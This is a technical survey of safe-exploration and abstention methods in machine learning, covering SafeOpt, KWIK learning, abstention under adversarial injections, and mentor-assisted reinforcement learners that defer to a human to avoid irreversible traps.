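A learner can have a failure budget of zero if it knows one safe place to start and safety changes gradually from there. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tuning machines, starts from a safe seed, a set of settings that the designer knows to be safe. It measures each setting's safety margin, which is how far the setting is from the danger limit. If a setting's margin is at least 3 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance between settings, every setting within 1.5 units is safe. The learner can then measure those settings and extend the safe region further.

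Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted this to environments with traps. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if it can reach it safely and return through states it has already classified as safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements.

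A test of SafeMDP used real elevation data for a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, where a rover that tries to climb too steep a slope may be damaged and one that enters a crater cannot leave. In 525 steps, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that ignored the return path got stuck, and a version that ignored the slopes crossed the crater's edge. The test is good evidence for requiring a way back but weaker evidence for the guarantee, because it used less cautious settings than the theorem requires. Those settings aim for safety at each step, not over the whole run.

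The algorithm requires the designer to supply a great deal of prior knowledge: the seed, the effects of every action, a limit on how fast safety can change with distance, and a bound on the safety function's "norm", which measures how irregular the function is. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt's guarantee also depends on the norm bound, which is hard to set in practice. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add that implementations usually rely on rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they typically know, so they cannot ensure that these algorithms are safe. It cites experiments in which a wrong bound led to significant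 safety violations.

Fiedler and Menn's alternative drops the norm bound but keeps the limit on how fast safety can change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm bound. It proposes deliberately overestimating the norm from data, and gives its own proof of safety for this method.

Even with the right bounds, the learner may be unable to move beyond the actions it initially knows are safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers a learner whose safe actions reveal nothing more about which other actions are safe. If every known safe action has a loss of 1 and every other action has a loss of 0, a learner that must be safe in every round loses 1 every round, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. A learner that stays outside the door to Heaven or Hell also has linear regret.

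### Spending a few failures

Allowing a learner a few failures can help it find safe regions that are cut off from its seed. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a learner that looks for the best setting of a machine in a fixed number of trials, of which only a fixed number may fail. It needs a statistical model of how results vary between settings, but no safe seed. In each trial, it uses the number of trials and failures it has left to decide whether to keep exploring a known safe region or risk a failure elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, it used its failures more efficiently than earlier methods and generally found better settings.

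Marco and colleagues intend this approach for failures such as broken drill bits. For autonomous driving, where a failure can kill someone, they recommend methods that allow no failures.

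## Declining to answer when unsure

A learner that must not fail can also decline to answer. A bank's program can pass a doubtful payment to an employee, and a diagnostic program can leave an unusual case to a doctor. Theorists call this abstention. If abstaining does no harm, a learner can replace its mistakes with abstentions, and theorists work out how many abstentions this takes. jessicat (2016) argues in *Reliable prediction*, an entry on an AI safety wiki, that a predictor for high-stakes uses should either be reliable or indicate when it might not be.

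### Answering only when every rule agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal requirement, usually abbreviated to KWIK. An adversary picks the true rule from a known list and then chooses the inputs. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer. One wrong answer makes the run a failure. The probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of abstentions must stay below its own limit however long the run.

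The simplest method keeps a list of the rules that fit every answer seen so far. If they all give the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because the true rule is on the list. If their answers differ, the learner abstains, sees the right answer and crosses off the rules that gave a wrong one. The learner therefore makes no mistakes, and because each abstention removes at least one rule, a learner that starts with 1,024 rules abstains at most 1,023 times.

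Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a group will fight. Twenty regulars can form about a million groups, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. Random outcomes make this harder. Under their bound, a learner that must state a coin's chance of heads to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, may have to abstain for about 26,500 tosses before answering.

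A learner can also answer every time by following the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules makes at most 10 mistakes.

### What one permitted mistake saves

Useful compromises exist between 1,023 abstentions and 10 mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) describes a learner that may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer. If fewer than 32 rules (the square root of 1,024) give the minority answer, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise, it abstains.

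Every abstention before the first mistake removes at least 32 rules, so there are at most 32 such abstentions. A mistake leaves at most 31 rules. The learner then answers only when all the remaining rules agree, so it abstains at most 30 more times. The total is at most 62 abstentions instead of 1,023, and changing the threshold as the list shrinks reduces it to about 45. The same calculation solves the well-known puzzle of how many drops it takes, with two eggs, to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The first broken egg corresponds to the permitted mistake.

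*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class of rules. The table shows the limit for 1,024 rules, which is exact when the rules are cut-offs. Other classes of that size do at least as well.

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes and abstentions together, at most |
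|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Five of the majority learner's ten mistakes can therefore become abstentions with no added penalty. But permitting the first mistake prevents far more abstentions than permitting any later one, and that first mistake could be the catastrophe. Sayedi and colleagues give an extreme case, in which exactly one input has a different label from all the others. Suppose that one of 1,024 inputs is dangerous. A learner that may make no mistakes may have to abstain 1,023 times. A learner that may make one mistake never has to abstain, because it can answer "safe" until it is wrong, but it is wrong on the dangerous input.

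### Hostile inputs in a random stream

When the cut-off can be any number from 0 to 1, an adversary can always pick a reading from the gap where the cut-off may still lie, which forces a learner with a limit on its mistakes to abstain without end. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by assuming a weaker adversary. Some inputs are genuine, meaning they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The adversary chooses and injects the others, and there may be any number of them. The learner never finds out which inputs were genuine, but the right answer always follows the same true rule. The learner's error is the number of its mistakes in all rounds plus the number of its abstentions on genuine inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs don't count.

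In this model, the cautious learner does very well with cut-offs. It is never wrong, because it answers only when a reading lies outside the gap. The nth genuine reading can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier genuine reading on its side. All orders of the genuine readings are equally likely, so the chance of this is at most 2 in n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of wrong abstentions is therefore at most about 28. Injected readings cannot raise this number, because they can only narrow the gap.

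The cautious learner also does badly on other simple rules. Suppose readings are dangerous between two unknown limits. Until the first dangerous reading appears, a tiny dangerous interval could lie between any two safe readings, so a learner that never risks a mistake abstains on every new reading. Goel and colleagues let the learner answer "safe" between two safe readings. It then makes at most one mistake, which is again to call the first dangerous reading safe.

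For general classes, Goel and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. The learner measures its uncertainty by the probability that the remaining rules can label a few fresh genuine inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it computes what this probability would become under either answer. If the probability would stay large under both, the learner abstains, which rarely happens on a genuine input. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave the probability higher. If that answer is wrong, the probability falls by at least 40%, which limits the number of mistakes. For a class of VC dimension d, the learner makes at most d² ln T mistakes and 6d wrong abstentions in expectation.

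This algorithm works with one number of fresh inputs at a time, and its allowance of mistakes starts again whenever that number changes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all the numbers into a single sum, in which the probability for k fresh inputs has weight β^k. The sum starts below (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1, and shrinks by at least a quarter with every mistake. A larger β makes abstentions rarer. The limits are

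mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected wrong abstentions ≤ 2T/β

With d = 10 and both T and β equal to a million, this gives 480 mistakes and 2 wrong abstentions, compared with about 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrong abstentions for the earlier algorithm.

The cut-off example shows the drawback of abstaining so rarely. If genuine readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum is 1 plus β times the width of the gap. With β at a million, the learner guesses on every reading until the gap is narrower than one millionth, and each wrong guess at least halves the gap. It can therefore make about 20 mistakes, whereas the cautious learner makes none and wrongly abstains about 28 times. If a mistake is a catastrophe, the cautious learner is far better. Changing β doesn't help, because the limit on mistakes falls below 1 only when β is less than about 1/(3d), and the limit on wrong abstentions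 is then larger than the number of rounds.

### When the genuine distribution is unknown

A learner usually doesn't know the distribution, and it cannot estimate it from past inputs because some of them were injected. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, showed that not knowing the distribution can lead to many more errors. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, an adversary can force any such learner to make on the order of √T errors in T rounds, or about 1,000 in a million. They also gave an algorithm for rules that divide a plane with a straight line, which makes on the order of T^(2/3) errors, or about 10,000 in a million rounds. It relies on small sets of labelled examples that justify a prediction no matter what else the adversary has injected.

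Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, were the first to cover every class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a copy of the learner for every set of rounds up to a certain size. Each copy treats the rounds in its set as genuine and estimates the distribution from them alone. At least one copy has a set with only genuine inputs. A voting scheme combines the copies and does not much worse than the best one. There are far too many copies to run in practice, so the result only proves what is possible.

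Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm uses a weighted count instead of estimating the distribution, because an adversary can distort any average by repeatedly injecting the same input. It counts the groups of past inputs whose answers would be undetermined if the learner had seen only the answers to the other inputs. Repeated inputs add nothing to this count, because the answer to one copy determines the answer to the others. Older inputs get larger weights, so the learner resolves old uncertainties first. Computing the count still typically takes time that grows exponentially with d.

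The table compares the two algorithms over a million rounds with d = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes the adversary plans all its injections before the run.

| Mistakes | Wrong abstentions, Yu and Blanchard | Wrong abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 460,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 31,600 | 31,600 | 32 |

In the last column, the product of mistakes and wrong abstentions is always about a million. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every class. If the adversary can react to the learner during the run, both papers' results require the class to have extra structure, which linear classifiers have.

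On the hardest classes, a learner that makes almost no mistakes must abstain wrongly very often. Yu and Blanchard prove that for one class of VC dimension 1, some adversary forces any learner either to have an expected number of mistakes of at least 1/32 or to abstain wrongly in at least half of all rounds. A learner safe enough to survive a long run would therefore be nearly useless on this class.

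The proof by Blanchard and colleagues uses rules that mark a hidden path through a tree as dangerous. At each fork on the path, one of many branches is dangerous and the others are safe, so calling a new branch safe is usually right, but not always. The learner sees branches from many forks and cannot tell which one fork supplies the genuine inputs. Cut-offs are much easier, since the cautious learner can manage with 28 wrong abstentions without knowing the distribution.

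### Wrong lists, hidden answers and moving cars

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule is on the learner's list. If it isn't, every rule on the list may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer without warning. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a list with a single rule, such as "everything is safe", when the truth may differ from it on one input. A learner that must make no mistakes then has to abstain on every new input. More generally, if the truth may differ from the nearest rule on k inputs, then for some classes of rules a learner with a limited number of abstentions must make at least k mistakes. With 1,024 rules and one exception, a learner that may make two mistakes can keep its mistakes and abstentions to at most 260 in total.

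*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops this assumption by assigning a loss to each mistake and each abstention and bounding regret. KWIK roughly corresponds to an infinite loss for mistakes. With any finite loss, the learner may make some mistakes.

The cautious learner also needs to see the right answer after it abstains. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that the version of KWIK that permits a few mistakes requires the right answer in every round. An employee who reviews a suspicious payment can supply that answer, but a doctor who withholds a drug does not find out whether it would have harmed the patient. A learner that answers only when it is certain learns nothing from its own answers, so if it also learns nothing when it abstains, it never improves.

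The algorithms for injected inputs can work without seeing the correct answer after they abstain, with the same or nearly the same bounds. But without those answers, the version by Blanchard and colleagues rules out hypotheses only after a mistake, so it suits tasks where mistakes are tolerable, such as sorting email.

Finally, abstaining has to be safe. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer processor that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it abstains, it waits for the result, which is slower but never wrong. Yu and Blanchard suggest that abstention could trigger a cautious default or a human review. For a self-driving car in unfamiliar weather, Goel and colleagues propose handing control to the driver, which only works if the driver is paying attention.

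What a system does after "I don't know" matters as much as when it says so. Li and colleagues designed KWIK partly for learners that explore. In their route-finding example, the agent assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, so it tries that road. In an environment with traps, the same optimism leads a learner into Hell.

Stopping is itself dangerous for a car on a motorway, and the bounds do not limit how often it would stop, because they cover only abstentions on genuine inputs. If an adversary injects 500,000 of a million inputs, a learner can abstain on every injected input without any of those abstentions counting as an error. Someone who puts misleading signs along a road could make the car brake at every one.

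## Asking a mentor, with a known list of possible environments

A learner that is unsure what to do can also let a mentor act in its place. In Heaven or Hell, it has to do this only once. Suppose the learner knows that it is in one of the two worlds and that the mentor always goes to Heaven. If it lets the mentor choose, it arrives in Heaven and learns from the mentor's action which world it is in. Its regret is zero in both worlds, whereas a learner without a mentor has linear regret in at least one.

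Asking a mentor works here because the learner has a complete list of the possible environments and knows what the mentor would do in each. Kosoy used such a list to prove a regret bound for a learner that asks for help in environments with traps, which was the first such bound to Kosoy's knowledge.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's learner acts in an MDP with finitely many states. It always sees the current state and knows the reward of every state, but it doesn't know the effects of its actions. In each round it either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. If it delegates, it sees which action the mentor picks, and that action has the same effect as if the learner had taken it. The learner starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes the effects of every action and the probability that the mentor takes each action in each state.

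Kosoy requires the mentor to be "sane". In every state, a sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, so it never enters a trap. It also takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε in every state.

The second condition is weak. With ε = 0.1, the mentor may waste nine moves out of ten, and might complete a task that needs ten correct moves in a row only once in ten billion attempts. But regret is measured against the optimal policy from the start, so the learner cannot just delegate all the time. For example, in a bandit problem without traps, a mentor who picks actions at random is sane, and a learner that always delegates to this mentor has linear regret.

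The learner works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it checks the planned action against every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor would never take that action in the current state under one of them, the learner delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
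3. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that the mentor might take under all the remaining hypotheses, and delegates when there are none.

The learner doesn't need to be told which states are traps, because a sane mentor never enters one, so any action the mentor might take is safe. Cohen and colleagues describe the learner as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. Kosoy told a reader that this was not quite right, because the learner generalises. If seeing the mentor cross one bridge rules out every hypothesis under which the mentor avoids bridges, the learner can cross other bridges without asking.

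The learner delegates rarely because it gains information each time. Suppose the mentor would never take the planned action under one remaining hypothesis but would take it with probability above ε under another. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the mentor's choice gives the learner, on average, information of at least order ηε. The learner starts with ln N units of uncertainty, so it delegates at most ln N / (ηε) times, up to a constant factor.

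The threshold η also creates the main danger. The learner discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N − 1), and may then enter a trap. Kosoy therefore uses a smaller η for longer runs.

### How long the run has to be

Kosoy measures the length of a run with the discount factor γ. The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. The learner must know H in advance. Its regret is at most

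C × Ξ × H^(3/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, and t is roughly the reward lost through the worst non-fatal error, averaged over the hypotheses. (Kosoy writes it as t̄.) C is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The number of delegations grows as H^(1/4).

The exponent 3/4 comes from balancing four kinds of loss. The learner may discard the true hypothesis, lose reward when it changes plans between intervals, follow a wrong hypothesis, or delegate to a mentor who acts badly. If η shrinks as 1/H^(1/4) and the intervals lengthen as H^(1/4), each loss shrinks as 1/H^(1/4) relative to the total reward.

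With two hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, Ξ is the fourth root of 64 × 0.693 × 14 × 2, or about 5.94. If C is set to 1 for illustration, the regret bound falls below 10% of the total reward only when H exceeds about 12.4 million. At that horizon, the probability of more than K delegations is at most about 0.1 + 923/K. For K = 9,230, which is less than 0.1% of the rounds, the bound is about 20%.

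The chance of discarding the true hypothesis also falls slowly as the horizon H grows. With two hypotheses and η = 1/H^(1/4), it is at most 1.7% at this horizon and at most 0.1% when H is a trillion. The total risk still goes to zero as H grows, as survival over a whole run requires.

These figures are for the shortest possible list, which has two hypotheses. With ten, the horizon needed for a 10% bound rises from 12.4 million to about 645 billion, because it grows with the sixth power of N. The bound is probably very loose, since the learner in Heaven or Hell needs only one delegation. But nobody can rely on a learner to do better than its bound on a problem where the answer isn't already clear.

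### Why a sane mentor should exist

A researcher asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that such a mentor exists. To avoid every catastrophic action, the mentor would need to understand much of the AI system's decision-making, including its model of the world.

Kosoy replied that a person may well act sanely when working alone, but not after taking over from an AI system halfway through a task. Even if the system had made the same moves the person would have made, the person would not know the reasoning behind them and could not continue the plan. Kosoy suggested that the mentor keep a diary of this reasoning. The diary counts as part of the environment, so a learner that does only what the mentor might do has to write in it too.

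The researcher still objected that a mentor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors cannot act sanely if the AI system is in the middle of building one, and that making the system write out its plan first amounts to demanding transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought the method would produce transparency without separate techniques. The mentor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the learner would not either. This argument depends on the explanation being correct and on the mentor being able to tell whether it is, and Kosoy did not analyze it formally.

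Kosoy had already conceded part of the point in an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which calls a version of the requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world. The post also notes that the requirement rules out using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid them all. Sanity was itself a relaxation of Kosoy's previous requirement that the optimal action be the mentor's most likely one. A further variant lets the learner deal with catastrophes that the mentor could not handle alone, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate. The announcement acknowledges that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

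### Mentored agents for any computable environment

Cohen and colleagues dropped the short list of environments and the finite set of states. Their paper with the incapacitation theorem also presents an agent called Mentee, whose list contains every environment with computable probabilities. The mentor does all of Mentee's exploring. Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor for the next few steps, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

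They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful just by avoiding traps, though it is generous to assume that a mentor knows where all of them are.

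In the long run, Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the mentor would get from the same position. This guarantee is weak when traps exist, because a mentor who takes over in Hell also earns nothing. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an untried action are wrong.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this second weakness. Their agent collects possible environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these environments is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest score.

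The agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and computes the reward that mentor would get there. It defers if this exceeds the worst-case reward of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero. As with Mentee, the agent defers less and less often, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

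The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, for example a particular explosion, we can define an environment identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero forever after the event. Until the event happens, the agent's experience cannot distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps this environment among those it considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. So the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor. This reverses the argument behind the incapacitation theorem, in which an agent has to keep pressing a button because the next press might bring paradise.

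With w the prior probability of the true environment and c the copy's prior probability relative to it, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Nobody has to define the event or be able to recognise it, as long as a computer could detect it within the resources allowed to the agent's environment models. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a limit of 1% requires 1 − β to be 10^−11.

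Such an agent may not be very useful. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so high pessimism also discourages useful things that the mentor has never brought about. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can beat its mentor in a simple case. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. For complex environments, they argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% certain on the evidence, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit them. At β = 99%, however, the safety bound in the example above is ten million, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The arguments for the agent's usefulness and its safety therefore rely on very different values of β.

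### Copying the mentor

An agent that only imitates its mentor gives up the chance to do better, but its performance can be compared with that of the mentor acting from the start. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that assigns probabilities to possible mentors instead of possible environments. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

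Suppose there are two leading models. Under the first, the mentor goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. Under the second, the mentor goes left 40% of the time and right 60%. The imitator goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the mentor with probability 30%. If the first model is true, the overall probability of going right, including when the mentor is asked and goes right, is 39%, which is 1.3 times the mentor's own 30%. As long as the true model remains among the leading ones, the imitator is never more than twice as likely as the mentor to take any action, so it never takes one that the mentor would never take.

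In a simulation, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and a client left for good once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. On average over 20 runs, it asked the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left.

The proved bounds are much weaker. They guarantee that asking becomes rare and that events very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment responds in the same way whoever acts. With two actions, two equally likely models, and a setting that keeps the truth among the leading models with 99% probability, the bound on asking allows the learner to ask in every round for about a billion rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound on the probability of a bad event under the imitator is informative (below 1) only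 if the event's probability under the mentor is less than about 1 in 10^42,800. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether better rates are possible.

The four learners compare as follows.

| Learner | Comparator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative learner | The optimal policy from the start | Regret of order H^(3/4) |
| Mentee | The mentor, from the learner's current position | At least matches the comparator eventually, with no time limit |
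| Pessimistic agent | The mentor, from the learner's current position | The same, and probably causes no unprecedented event of a given kind |
| Imitator | The mentor acting from the start | Very unlikely events stay unlikely |

### Trying out a policy instead of asking for advice

Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, instead let the learner specify a policy and request a roll-out, which is a record of what happens when that policy runs. Their algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, it has what they call active regret of order √T after T steps and uses only about log T steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, over a million steps that is an active regret of 1,000 and about 14 steps of roll-outs. On small grid worlds, it did better than UCRL and R-Max, another standard algorithm.

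This removes the need for a sane mentor, because the learner proposes the policies itself. But a policy that leads to Hell also leads there in a roll-out, so the roll-outs must happen where a disaster does no harm, as in Taylor's scheme of tests.

### Whether anyone can write the list

Kosoy's guarantee fails without warning if the true environment is missing from the list. Suppose the list has two hypotheses, and under both the mentor sometimes uses a certain door. If the mentor in fact never uses it because it leads to a trap, the learner may go through it without asking. Cautious predictors that answer when all their rules agree have the same weakness.

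A longer list is safer but makes the bound useless. Even an MDP with only ten states and four actions, where each action in each state leads to one unknown state, has 10^40 possible versions. Listing them all would raise the horizon needed for a 10% bound to about 10^247 rounds. The number of states doesn't appear in Kosoy's formula, but it affects the bound greatly by increasing the number of hypotheses. Kosoy expected that a better bound would depend on the structure of the list and could stay small even for a long one.

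Cohen and Hutter can put every computable environment on their list, so the true environment is almost certainly on it. But no computer can calculate the probabilities in general, and they say the agent is practical only with a very simple list. The imitator can use a more restricted list, such as all programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs getting higher prior probability. A mentor whose behaviour takes a 1,000-bit program to describe has a prior probability of about 10^−301, and the bound on how much the imitator asks grows with roughly the fourth power of the inverse of that probability.

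Letting the mentor act alone at first can help a lot. If each of the mentor's choices ruled out half of the remaining probability, about 1,000 choices would identify that program. But Cohen and colleagues point out that progress is very slow when each wrong model differs from the truth in only one step. Rare dangers are likely to produce such models, because two mentors may behave alike for years and differ only in an emergency.

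They also accept that any computational model of a mentor will differ somewhat from the real mentor, and they leave to later work the case where the list is only approximately right. A learner doesn't need a list of environments if it asks the mentor whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen.

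## Asking a mentor when the situation is unfamiliar

If a doctor has told a diagnostic program to ignore a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, the program can probably ignore a 3.1-millimetre spot of the same density in the same place without asking again. Plaut and colleagues base two papers on this kind of inference. Their learner only needs to measure how far apart two situations are, and it asks the mentor when no recorded situation is close enough. In the first paper the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and in the second it also has to earn rewards in an environment with traps.

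### Local generalization

Each situation in the first paper is a list of n numbers, such as the size, density and position of a spot. In each round the learner either acts or queries the mentor, who then picks the action. The payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the learner should survive the whole run nearly as often as the mentor would. The learner never sees a payoff, because people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

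Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Both payoffs are for the same situation x. The first comes from the mentor's own choice in x, and the second from copying the mentor's choice in x′. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, copying the doctor's decision from a 3-millimetre spot to a 3.1-millimetre spot adds at most one percentage point of risk. The assumption covers only actions that the mentor has taken in nearby situations. Any other action may be certain to cause a catastrophe, so the learner must never experiment with one.

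The learner needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose the mentor's action is always safe and every other action is always fatal, so a single error ends the run. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with sublinear queries to the mentor cannot reliably avoid such an error, even if the mentor follows a simple rule and the inputs are well spread out.

Real risks can change abruptly. If spots become dangerous at exactly 3 millimetres, two spots just either side of that line are almost the same size but carry different risks. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding of the situation would put those two spots far apart, and that the learner doesn't need to know the encoding or the constant L, only the distance to the nearest situation on record. This is a fair reply, but it moves part of the problem into the distance measure, which has to reflect where the danger begins.

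### A safe mentor that the learner cannot match

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries a learner makes grows more slowly than T, there are problems on which its chance of survival goes to 0 while the mentor's is 1. Regret is the difference between these chances, so it goes to 1, the worst possible value.

The construction has two actions, and the situation is a random number between 0 and 1. That interval is divided into 10,000 sections of equal width, and a coin flip for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action never causes a catastrophe. The risk of the other action is zero at both edges of the section and rises towards the middle as steeply as L allows. With L = 1, it peaks at half the section's width, or 1 in 20,000, and averages 1 in 40,000. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the coin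 flips can be independent without violating the assumption, so a query in one section reveals nothing about any other.

Suppose a learner plays a million rounds with 1,000 queries. The queries reveal the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. About 900,000 rounds fall in the other 9,000 sections, where the learner can only guess, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Its total risk is 450,000/40,000 = 11.25, and its chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000. Knowing L and all million inputs in advance would not help the learner. A mentor who knows the coin flips survives with certainty.

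This works only with an intermediate number of sections. If there are too few, the learner can ask about every one, and if there are too many, each is so narrow that a wrong guess hardly matters.

| Sections | Total risk with 1,000 queries | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 31 | 3 in 10^14 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 88% |

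The total risk is largest when there are twice as many sections as queries, at about L × T / (32 × queries). This grows without limit whenever queries grow more slowly than T. If the learner asks in a tenth of all rounds, the construction can force a total risk of only about 0.31, however long the run.

The weakness of the construction is that nobody could learn to predict its mentor, even if errors were harmless. With 10,000 coin flips there are 2^10,000 possible mentors, and the number of sections has to grow with the horizon, so the class of possible mentors has infinite VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues therefore turn to classes that ordinary online learning can handle. These either have finite Littlestone dimension, or have finite VC dimension and face an adversary that cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily on any small region. In their conference slides, they summarise their positive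 result for these classes as follows: if a class is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with catastrophic risk, given a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

### Few errors, each of them cheap

The algorithm combines a version of Hedge with a test of familiarity. It keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following. (If the class is infinite, it uses a finite list of rules that approximates the class closely.) In each round it does the following:

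1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor. It then lowers the weight of every rule that would have picked a different action. One answer is enough to score all the rules, because the learner knows what each of them would have done.
2. Otherwise it draws a rule at random according to the weights and notes which action that rule proposes.
3. It looks for the nearest situation on record in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is farther away than a set distance, the learner asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record. If not, it takes the proposed action.

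Step 3 considers only situations in which the mentor took the same action. If the mentor chose to operate on a very similar patient, that is no evidence that it is safe to send this one home.

The Hedge part limits the number of errors, meaning rounds in which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. With N rules, one of which is the mentor's, the expected number of errors is at most 2 ln N / p². The familiarity test limits the risk each error can add. The learner only copies an action that the mentor took in a situation within the set distance of the current one, so by local generalization that risk is at most L times the distance. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on total regret.

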